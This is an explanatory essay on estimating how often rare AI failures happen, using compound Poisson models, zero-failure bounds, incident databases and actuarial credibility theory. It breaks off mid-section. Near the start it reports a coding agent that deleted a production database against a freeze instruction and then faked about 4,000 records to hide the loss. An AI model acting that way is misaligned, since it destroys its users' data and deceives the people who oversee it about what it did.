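# Estimating Rates of Rare AI Failures with Credibility Theory and Catastrophe Modelling

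## Why rare AI failures are hard to count

Actuaries estimate for insurers how often losses will happen and how large they will be. For house fires and car crashes, they can start from millions of past cases. They can't do this for serious AI failures, because there are few of them, nobody records them well, and the systems change every few months. Insurers still have to set prices, firms have to decide which systems to deploy, and courts may have to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. All of them need to estimate the rate of an event they have seldom or never seen.

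Most of the firms in this position are deployers, firms that use an AI system in their own products or operations. They usually build on a general-purpose model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, and so is a software firm whose engineers hand work to a coding agent (an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision).

### From bad output to paid claim

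The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and financial loss counts as harm to property. A serious incident involves a death or similarly grave harm, though each jurisdiction may set that threshold differently. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards rather than incidents. The EU's AI Act has a very similar list of harms in its definition of a "serious incident" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

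*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. The agent then faked about 4,000 records to cover the loss. Other kinds of incident include a chatbot giving harmful advice and a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

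A bad output becomes an incident only when it causes harm. A chatbot may invent a refund policy a thousand times without harming anyone if no customer relies on it. Air Canada's chatbot caused a minor incident when it invented a refund policy, a customer relied on it, and the airline had to honour the discount.

An incident also doesn't always lead to a paid claim. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a deployer $40,000 and the firm's policy has a deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) of $50,000. The insurer pays nothing and may have no record of the incident. An exclusion for AI losses has the same effect on a loss of any size, and a policy limit caps what the insurer pays on the largest losses. Conversely, a policy that never mentions AI may oblige the insurer to pay for an AI failure, which insurers call silent coverage.

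A "failure rate" means little until someone says which event it counts. Laboratory tests mostly measure bad outputs, public databases record some incidents, and insurers see claims. Converting a rate for one of these events into a rate for another requires an estimate, such as the share of bad outputs that hurt someone.

### Counts, sizes and total loss

Actuaries split a loss estimate into exposure, frequency and severity. Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a failure, such as the number of tasks, queries or miles driven. Frequency is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Severity is the size of the loss when an incident happens.

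The standard model for the number of incidents is the Poisson distribution. If incidents occur independently at a constant frequency λ, then over an exposure t the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(N = k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

The expected number of incidents is λt, and so is the variance. If a deployer's agent performs 200,000 tasks a year and causes a serious incident once in a million tasks, the expected number is 0.2 a year. The chance of no incidents in a year is e^(−0.2), or 82%, the chance of exactly one is 16%, and the chance of two or more is about 2%. An agent five times worse would cause one incident a year on average, but would still have a 37% chance of causing none. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a firm has the better agent.

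The statistical model assumes that the failure rate λ is constant and that failures are independent, but both assumptions can be wrong. An update to the underlying AI model can change λ suddenly, and a defect in an AI model that many firms share can make their failures occur together, which is the kind of risk catastrophe models are designed for.

Severity enters through the total. If N incidents occur and the losses are X₁, X₂ and so on, the year's total is

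S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

This is the compound Poisson model, in which a random number of incidents each cause a random loss. In its simplest form, the losses are independent of one another and of N, and all come from the same distribution. The mean of S is λt × E[X], the expected count times the average loss, and its variance is λt × E[X²]. Because the variance depends on the square of the loss, rare large incidents dominate it.

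A deployer that expects 100 incidents a year at $1,000 each has the same expected annual loss, $100,000, as one that expects a single $10 million incident in a hundred years. The standard deviation of the annual loss is $10,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. The first deployer will know its average loss quite well after a year or two, but the second will most likely see no incidents for decades.

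In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start by modelling catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, with the compound Poisson model. They point out that an analyst must already have some idea of what could go wrong before writing down a distribution for X. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet thought of. A count covers only the first group. This may matter a good deal for AI agents, which people put to new uses every few months, though it hardly matters for house fires.

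### What a clean record shows

The count is often zero. If a deployer runs an agent through 10,000 test tasks and sees no serious failure, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance of failure on each run, and let the runs be independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Find the p at which so clean a result would turn up only 5% of the time:

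(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would finish without a failure. This doesn't mean that the true rate is probably near 3/n, or that it has a 95% chance of being lower. To give the chance that it is lower, we would need a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate set before the data come in.

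Ten thousand clean runs thus show only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Whether that is good enough depends on exposure.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A system that fails on average once in a million queries still fails about once a day if it handles a million queries a day. A test of 10,000 runs on that system would produce no failures 99% of the time.

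Real use can supply the missing runs, but only for firms whose systems are heavily used. A service with a million queries a day collects three million in three days, while a deployer whose agent does 10,000 tasks a year would need 300 years. A single failure during those runs raises the number needed to support the same one-in-a-million limit from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. In an AI test, if graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Independence matters just as much. If the outcome depends mainly on the prompt, 10,000 runs made up of 100 prompts, each repeated 100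 times, may hold little more information than 100 runs, and the bound is then nearer 3% than 0.03%.

### The software results of 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models. Civil aviation had adopted a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this target still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. It was unclear whether anyone could show that a piece of software met the target.

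Also in 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which calculates how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails once in 10 billion hours on average. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

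Butler and Finelli then tried the available shortcuts, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement that follows each bug fix. They fitted one to data from a real experiment and found that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate met the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The case for redundancy depends on different versions of a program failing independently. If three teams write separate versions and each version fails once in a million runs, independence implies that two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had earlier run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. A test with no joint failures doesn't establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's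 examples, 100 years of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though the true rate of joint failure was a thousand times what independence implied. Deployers who use one AI model to check another face the same difficulty.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior and updates it with the data. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. An observer who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that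 the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe it before testing starts.

A good track record in building software gives only limited confidence in the next system. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. Fixing a fault may also introduce a worse one, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then existed for validating such extreme reliability in complex software, because there was too little evidence and better statistics could not supply more.

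Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found the basic message still valid. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up and the method for judging answers right or wrong could be trusted.

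The 1993 result is partly too pessimistic for AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a system to be tested at once, but a deployer can run thousands of copies of a model. Three million one-hour agent tasks would take about 340 years on one copy, or four months on 1,000 copies. That is expensive but possible, so a determined tester could test for a failure rate of one in a million, though not one in a billion. The doubts raised in 2011 then become the main obstacles. The test tasks must resemble what users will ask, somebody or something must grade three million results, and the model must stay the same long enough for the answer to be useful. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, which is about how long the test would take.

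### What an insurer needs from an estimate

An insurer needs three figures. The first is expected loss (frequency times exposure times average severity), which sets the core of the premium. The second is the spread around that loss, which determines how much capital the insurer must hold in reserve. Trout and colleagues stress that, for the same expected loss, a more variable risk needs far more capital and so costs more to cover. The third is the loss in a very bad year, and regulators typically ask for the loss that one year in 200 would exceed. That figure is about $130,000 for the deployer with 100 small incidents a year and the full $10 million for the one with a $10 million incident once a century. If the second deployer's true frequency were once in 250 years, the figure would be zero. Ten years without an incident would barely help to distinguish the two frequencies, because the chance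 of such a decade is 90% at once a century and 96% at once in 250 years.

Actuaries have three sets of tools for data this sparse. Credibility theory combines a deployer's own record with the average for a group of comparable risks. Extreme-value theory uses the largest results on record to estimate the chance of even larger ones. Catastrophe models simulate events that affect many parties at once and add up the losses.

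## What incident records can and cannot show

All three sets of tools start from some record of past failures, even if it is sparse. For AI, the counts come from public databases, lawsuits, insurers' claims and legally required reports. Most of these sources include no exposure data, so they provide incident counts but not rates.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that volunteers and editors build mostly from news articles. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, or about 50 a month worldwide. The OECD's similar service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, also relies on the news.

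Many of these entries have little to do with a deployer's own system going wrong. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify AIID incidents, and the model tagged about half of them as intentionally caused. A voice-cloning fraud is a real harm and belongs in the database, but a bank can learn almost nothing from it about how often its chatbot will give a customer the wrong answer.

It can also be hard to say who the deployer was. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, records three parties for each case: the deployer, the provider of the AI system and the upstream provider of the component that failed. Each is marked as named, described (such as "a US regional bank") or unknown (such as "scammers"). The coders work from the news articles and ignore the databases' own deployer fields, which follow other definitions. Under their rules, which draw on the EU's AI Act, a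 person using a chatbot privately isn't a deployer, but a provider that leaks its users' data counts as the deployer of that processing. Analysts using different rules could count quite different numbers of deployer failures in the same archive.

### Lawsuits

Counts of lawsuits vary even more. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Trout and colleagues took a George Washington University database of 415 entries, removed four duplicates, searched the rest for generative or frontier AI and kept 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025. The extra years can't explain much of the gap, since few people were suing over generative AI before 2023. Most of it must come from differences in what each group searched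 and what it accepted as an AI case.

Court opinions also cover a different mix of harms. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares AIID incidents with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of incidents, while the nearest category accounts for under 5% of opinions. A judge writes an opinion only if the plaintiff has a lawyer and a legal theory and does not settle first.

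Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study that combines 713 incidents with 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright come first among the harms it records, and deployers barely appear. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, Romanosky and Robinson of the research organisation RAND also used incident databases and federal lawsuits, along with insurers' regulatory filings. They found that most insurers have not stated a position on AI losses, according to a summary by Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

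Deepfakes and copyright suits would add few deployers to any sample, because deepfakes usually come from fraudsters or abusers with cheap tools, and the typical copyright suit accuses a model provider of training on protected work. A bank whose chatbot misquotes a mortgage rate will probably apologise and pay the customer, and no journalist or judge will hear of it. The near-absence of deployers is therefore weak evidence that they have few failures. It is somewhat better evidence that they have had few enormous ones, because a death or a nine-figure loss is hard to hide. Gallagher Re thinks that deployers of other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk. That is compatible with the 713-incident study, since a firm can carry a risk for years before it has a loss that is recorded in a database.

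### Insurers' claims

Claims files should be the best source because they record what a failure cost, but insurers rarely label a claim as an AI claim. In the insurer Allianz's annual survey of business risks, AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026. It doesn't reach the top 20 in claims data, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz says this is because many AI losses fall under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover, and most insurers can't yet track them. Michael Daum, who leads the company's centre for AI claims, said the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

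Daum may well be right, but we'd also expect a gap between fear and claims if businesses overrated the risk. We can't tell from the claims data which explanation is correct until insurers start recording AI's role in each loss.

Labelling won't be simple either. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes a report on privacy claims against websites, some under a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. Plaintiffs' lawyers argue that everyday tools such as tracking pixels and chatbots collect data unlawfully. A keyword search for "chatbot" would find some of these claims even though the chatbot worked as its owner intended.

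### Reports that the law requires

A duty to report could fix part of this problem, because reports would not depend on a journalist's interest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reporting systems, along with preventing repeat incidents and spotting new dangers. Three existing reporting duties differ a good deal in whom they cover.

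| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, which inform the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency office; urgent reports go to a public safety authority |
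| US road-safety regulator's standing general order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Crashes above set thresholds | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones with automated driving | The public, with some details redacted |

"High-risk" in Article 73 is a legal category that includes hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A deployer that identifies a serious incident involving such a system must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the underlying high-risk requirements, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Article 73 can therefore have produced at most four months of reports by December 2026. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose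 models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act requires the authorities to maintain confidentiality and creates no public register of incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines critical safety incidents narrowly. These include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Incident reports filed under it are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state's emergency office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, so the scheme had given outsiders no incident counts by December 2026.

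The regulator issued the road-safety order in 2021 and amended it in 2025. It is the only one of the three that gives outside analysts case-by-case data, which is a large part of why driverless cars have better failure data than other AI products.

None of these rules covers an ordinary deployer. The Replit agent that deleted a production database was not a self-driving system, was not on the EU's high-risk list and fell far below California's thresholds. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to pool their private claims data with the public record.

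### A ratio of incidents to usage

Road-safety researchers measure deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for frontier AI from public data. They asked only whether incidents or usage had grown faster between 2023 and 2025, and did not claim to estimate an absolute rate.

The incident index averages four series: generative and frontier AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, and Anthropic's disclosures about harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index averages five, including ChatGPT's weekly users, its daily messages and the number of tokens (chunks of text) that models process. Business spending on access to models counts twice, to balance the consumer figures. Each series is scaled to equal 1 in 2023, where data exist, before averaging.

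The incident index grew by roughly 100% a year. Growth of 100% is a doubling, so two years multiply it by about 4. Usage grew by roughly 350% a year, which means multiplying by 4.5 each year and by about 20 over two years. The ratio of incidents to usage in 2025 was therefore

4 / 20 = 0.20

of its 2023 level, a fall of about 80%. The unrounded indices are 3.77 and 19.26, which give 19.6%.

To see whether one source drove the result, Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn. The 2025 ratio then ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. They also removed series two at a time, and the ratio still fell in 35 of the 36 versions. It rose sharply in the version without the AIID and the lawsuits, which leaves only the two companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute that rise at least partly to the scarcity of 2023 data in those disclosures.

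Such a test can detect a result that depends on one unusual series, but not a bias that most of the series share. The exception shows that the fall depends on including either news reports or lawsuits. Another comparison deserves more attention because its incident and usage figures come from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation figure grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The main ratio fell by more than 50% a year on average. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some real improvement. Still, the size of the fall clearly depends on the choice of numerator and denominator. Dividing AIID incidents by business spending gives a fall of 91%, because spending grew 25-fold.

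Trout and colleagues acknowledge the other limitations. Three annual points can't establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes actual harms with misuse that companies stopped and allegations in court. The usage figures come mainly from consumers, whereas the report is about business agents, whose failures firms have reason to hide. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses, which can grow even as their frequency falls. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in showing that agents are insurable. The published caveats make it hard to dismiss the analysis as salesmanship, but the evidence is too weak to justify an insurer cutting a premium by 80%.

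### What under-reporting does to a trend

The AIID series has two biases that pull in opposite directions. Public excitement about AI brings more coverage of each incident, and then, as AI becomes routine, journalists lose interest. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the first effect. This matters because

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents reported

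and a fall in either factor looks the same from outside. Here is an invented case with the same growth as the two indices.

| | 2023 | 2025 if reporting stays the same | 2025 if reliability stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| True incidents | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share reported | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 40 | 8 | 8 |
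| True incidents per million tasks | 100 | 20 | 100 |

An analyst who sees only the tasks and the reports can't tell the last two columns apart. AI became five times more reliable in one column, while in the other it didn't improve and people reported a fifth as many of its failures.

A fivefold drop in reporting within two years would be extreme, and I would expect lawsuits, at least, to decline less than news coverage.

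If the share of incidents reported fell by only half, the true rate still fell by 60%. Some improvement is therefore likely, but these data do not show how large it was.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two incident databases.

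Suppose database A holds 60 incidents from one year, database B holds 40, and 24 appear in both. A has caught 24 of B's 40, or 60%. If A catches 60% of all incidents, whether or not B has them, then its own 60 must be 60% of the total. The total is about 100, or in general

N ≈ (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Together the databases hold 76 different incidents (60 + 40 − 24), so about 24 of the estimated 100 are in neither. Because the counts are small, the estimate of 100 could be off by roughly 18 in either direction by chance alone.

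The analyst must first decide which entries describe the same event. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, lists records from both the AIID and the OECD's collection for a New York injury case in which lawyers cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. It also lists one from each for a similar case in California, but only an OECD record for a Utah attorney who did the same thing. Missed matches inflate the estimate, which would rise from 100 to 120 if the analyst overlooked four of the 24 shared incidents.

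A worse problem is that the two databases aren't independent. Both rely on news reports, so an incident with enough coverage to appear in one is likely to appear in the other. Suppose there were 200 incidents and the press covered only 100 of them. The databases could hold 60 and 40 of those, with 24 in common, and the formula would give 100, missing every incident the press didn't cover. A news database and an insurer's claims file would make a better pair, because incidents reach them by different routes, but insurers seldom share their files.

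### Silent failures and disputed causes

Overlap methods cannot recover a failure that nobody noticed. A model that screens job applicants may wrongly reject a good candidate, who never learns why. A coding agent may leave a security hole that an attacker finds two years later. Insurers set money aside for losses that have happened but haven't yet been reported, and they base the amount on how late claims arrived in the past. This works for car crashes, but there is hardly any history of reporting delays for AI agents, and a failure that never comes to light has no delay to measure.

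Even when a loss is obvious, people may disagree about whether AI caused it. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove. Employees add to this grey area when they use public AI tools without approval and leave no record.

The Binance theft shows that the problem remains even when the facts are fairly well known. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in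 *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new part of an attack whose other steps needed no AI.

An analyst could reasonably code this as an AI incident, because attackers used a deployer's AI system against the deployer, or as theft, because hackers with months to prepare might have found another way in. The choice barely changes the estimated frequency, since it adds or removes only one event, but it greatly changes the estimated severity. If a record held 1,000 AI losses averaging $1 million each, adding this one would raise the average to about $7.3 million.

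## How credibility theory weights own experience against a wider average

A deployer with few incidents has two imperfect guides to its failure rate. Its own record describes the right system but is too short, while the average for similar firms rests on more data but describes other systems. Credibility theory combines the two:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × collective rate

Z is the credibility weight, which runs from 0 to 1. The collective is the group of comparable risks whose average the estimate uses. In *Credibility*, a chapter for trainee actuaries, Mahler and Dean (2001) give the example of a motorist who has had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population that averages 0.2. Good drivers have accidents too, so the motorist's true rate is probably somewhere between the two. A Z of 0.25 would put it at 0.3, but choosing Z is difficult.

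### Origins in workers' compensation

The formula comes from American workers' compensation insurance, which covers employers for injuries to their staff. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary*, Mowbray (1914) asked how much data an insurer needs before it can rely on a rate. Mowbray called a rate dependable if it had a high chance, such as 90%, of lying within a chosen margin, such as 10%, of the true rate. In a hypothetical table for California, 5.52% of workers a year suffered a temporary disability, and an insurer would need the records of 4,605 workers to estimate that rate dependably. Fatal accidents were rarer, affecting 0.06% of workers, and the insurer would need the records of 448,264 workers to meet the same standard.

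Few employers had anything like that many workers. Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, considered a machine shop that an insurer could charge either the average rate for all machine shops or a rate based on its own accidents. Whitney proposed a balance between the two, with

Z = expected accidents / (expected accidents + K)

Here the expected accidents are the number the shop would have at the average rate for its class, and K is a constant. The weight grows with the size of the shop and the danger of the work. K should be large when the shops in a class are much alike, because a shop with an unusual record has probably just had good or bad luck. Whitney thought it impractical to measure how much shops differ within each class and left K to judgment.

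Whitney also remarked that fires are so rare that one property's record is weak evidence, so insurers had to charge the property the class rate. Serious AI failures are closer to fires than to workshop injuries. The committee Whitney worked for put deaths and permanent total disability in one group and all other losses in another, which let it use a different K for each. An insurer of AI agents could do the same, giving a deployer's own record substantial weight for frequent minor errors but very little for the worst ones.

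### The 1,082-claim standard

Mowbray's approach became limited-fluctuation credibility. It sets the amount of data at which Z reaches 1 and gives smaller amounts a lower weight. A common standard sets that amount so that the observed number of claims has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the expected number.

Suppose that incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an expected number n. The variance is also n, so the standard deviation is √n. When n is large, the distribution is close to the normal bell curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard therefore requires

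0.05 × n ≥ 1.645 × √n

Dividing both sides by 0.05 × √n gives √n ≥ 32.9, and squaring gives n ≥ 1,082.

Choosing 90% and 5% is a matter of judgment. Mahler and Dean list alternatives from 18 claims, for an 80% chance of being within 30%, to 151,367, for a 99.99% chance of being within 1%. At a rate of 2 incidents per million tasks, a deployer would need about 541 million tasks to produce 1,082 incidents. Estimating the cost per task takes even more data because loss sizes vary too. If the standard deviation of loss size is three times the mean, the requirement rises tenfold, to about 10,800 incidents.

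Below the standard, actuaries use the square-root rule:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

The variance of an average is proportional to 1/n, and multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by Z². Setting Z² equal to n/1,082 therefore lets random variation in the firm's record move the estimate no more than it would for a firm that just met the standard. If a deployer has had four incidents in a million tasks, its record gets a weight of √(4/1,082), or about 0.06. With a collective average of 2 incidents per million tasks, the estimate is 0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × 2 = 2.12 per million.

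A clean record can get even less weight. Z should be calculated from the expected number of claims, but *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, notes that actuaries usually don't know this number and use the observed one instead. A deployer with no incidents then gets a Z of zero, however many tasks it has run. Using the number expected at the collective rate avoids this problem, but a million clean tasks would still only lower the estimate from 2 to 1.91.

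The method also treats the collective rate as certain. It limits the random variation from the firm's own record and gives all the remaining weight to the collective, however rough that average is. Whitney noticed that some class rates rested on too little experience, but thought it impractical to allow for this. *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors* (Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay, 2021) applies limits to both sources. In one of its methods, the error in each source, multiplied by its weight, must stay within a chosen margin with high probability.

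If a deployer expects four incidents, the standard deviation of its count is two, or 50% of the mean. If the collective rate is also uncertain by 50%, neither source can have a weight above 0.06 under the usual 90% probability and 5% margin. But the two weights must add up to 1, and no value of Z meets both conditions until the margin widens to about 41%. Baron and colleagues call this outcome "no credibility" and say it can arise when insurers cover a totally new type of event with little past experience, a description that fits AI agents fairly well.

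### Bühlmann's formula

In 1965 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann told a conference in Lucerne that the Americans' credibility formulas had worked very well and that many actuaries had tried to prove them from general principles. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann (1967) derived the weight Z that brings the estimate closest to the truth on average.

Let m be a deployer's true rate, μ the average true rate in the collective, and X̄ the deployer's average result over n periods. The weight given to X̄ relative to μ depends on two variances. The variance within risks, v, measures how much a single period's result varies around the deployer's true rate, averaged over all deployers. The variance between risks, a, measures how much true rates differ between deployers.

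The error in the estimate is

Z × (X̄ − m) + (1 − Z) × (μ − m)

The term with X̄ is the luck in the deployer's record, and the term with μ is the deployer's real difference from the average. They are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a

This is smallest when Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × a, which gives

Z = n / (n + K), where K = v/a

Bühlmann's result doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution. K is the number of periods at which the deployer's record and the collective get equal weight.

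Mahler and Dean illustrate the two variances with dice. Suppose that 60% of the dice in a bag have four sides, 30% have six and 10% have eight. Someone draws a die and rolls it without showing us the die, and we have to estimate its long-run average. The three kinds average 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The variance within dice is 2.15 and the variance between them is 0.45, so K is about 4.8. One roll gets a weight of 0.17, and the average of five rolls gets 0.51. If every die in the bag had four sides, the variance between them would be zero, and no number of rolls should change the estimate. The square-root rule does not account for these differences between members.

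Deployers also differ in size, and one firm may run 10,000 tasks in its first year and 2 million in its second. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a version for unequal exposure in 1970. Their work is still the theoretical foundation for *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025), which builds credibility weighting into a neural network. The Bühlmann–Straub weight is

Z = t / (t + K)

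where t is the total exposure and v is now the variance for one unit of exposure. An exercise in the textbook chapter has a company with 9, 12 and 15 vehicles in successive years and 13 claims in all, or 0.36 per vehicle-year. The collective averages 0.5, with a variance of 0.5 within risks and 0.05 between them, so K is 10 vehicle-years. The company's 36 vehicle-years earn a Z of 0.78 and an estimate of 0.39. With 18 vehicles the next year, it should expect about seven claims.

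### Estimating K from a portfolio

An insurer with many policyholders can estimate K from their records. It estimates the variance within risks from how much each policyholder's results change from year to year. To estimate the variance between risks, it starts with the variance of the policyholders' averages. Those averages would differ by chance even if all the policyholders were identical, so the insurer subtracts the part due to chance, v/n.

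Poisson counts make this easier, because their variance equals their mean. Mahler and Dean describe a large group of policyholders who average 0.652 claims, with a variance of 0.989. If they all had the same true rate, the variance would be about 0.652. The remaining 0.337 comes from real differences in their rates, so K is 0.652/0.337, or 1.9, and one year's record gets a weight of 0.34.

With few members, the subtraction can give a negative variance. In another exercise from the textbook chapter, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years and another has 3, 0 and 3. Their averages are 1 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5. The variance within each record is 3, so chance alone should give the three-year averages a variance of 3/3 = 1. The estimated variance between the policyholders is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so the method produces no usable K.

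Even a positive credibility weight can depend on the fitting method when there are few groups. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives an example with three groups and four observations in each, where maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, puts a weight of 0.74 on a group's own experience. The usual unbiased formula, which divides by two instead of three when computing the spread of the group averages, gives 0.83 on the same data. With hundreds of groups, the two methods would nearly agree.

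If ten AI deployers have each run a million tasks at the same true rate of 2 incidents per million, the variance between their true rates is zero. An estimate of that variance from their incident counts would typically be off by about 1 in either direction, so a true variance of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Insurers may have even less data, since *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that systematic claim histories for AI agents don't yet exist.

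Small counts also make rankings unreliable. Among those ten identical deployers, there is a 77% chance that at least one has no incidents and a 79% chance that at least one has four or more. A customer comparing the raw rates could conclude that one firm is safe and another dangerous, even though their underlying risk is the same. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026), which uses the same kind of weighting for near-collisions and other intrusions on US runways, cites earlier work showing that rankings based on small counts mostly reflect chance.

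Even when an insurer can estimate K, the estimate is uncertain. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) warns that analysts who treat an estimated prior as the true one understate their uncertainty. A hierarchical model avoids this by giving the prior's parameters a probability distribution, but with a small portfolio the range of plausible answers will be very wide.

### The gamma-Poisson model

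Bühlmann's formula gives the best estimate that can be written as a weighted average of own experience and the wider average. A full Bayesian calculation could in principle do better, but in one important case the two give the same estimate.

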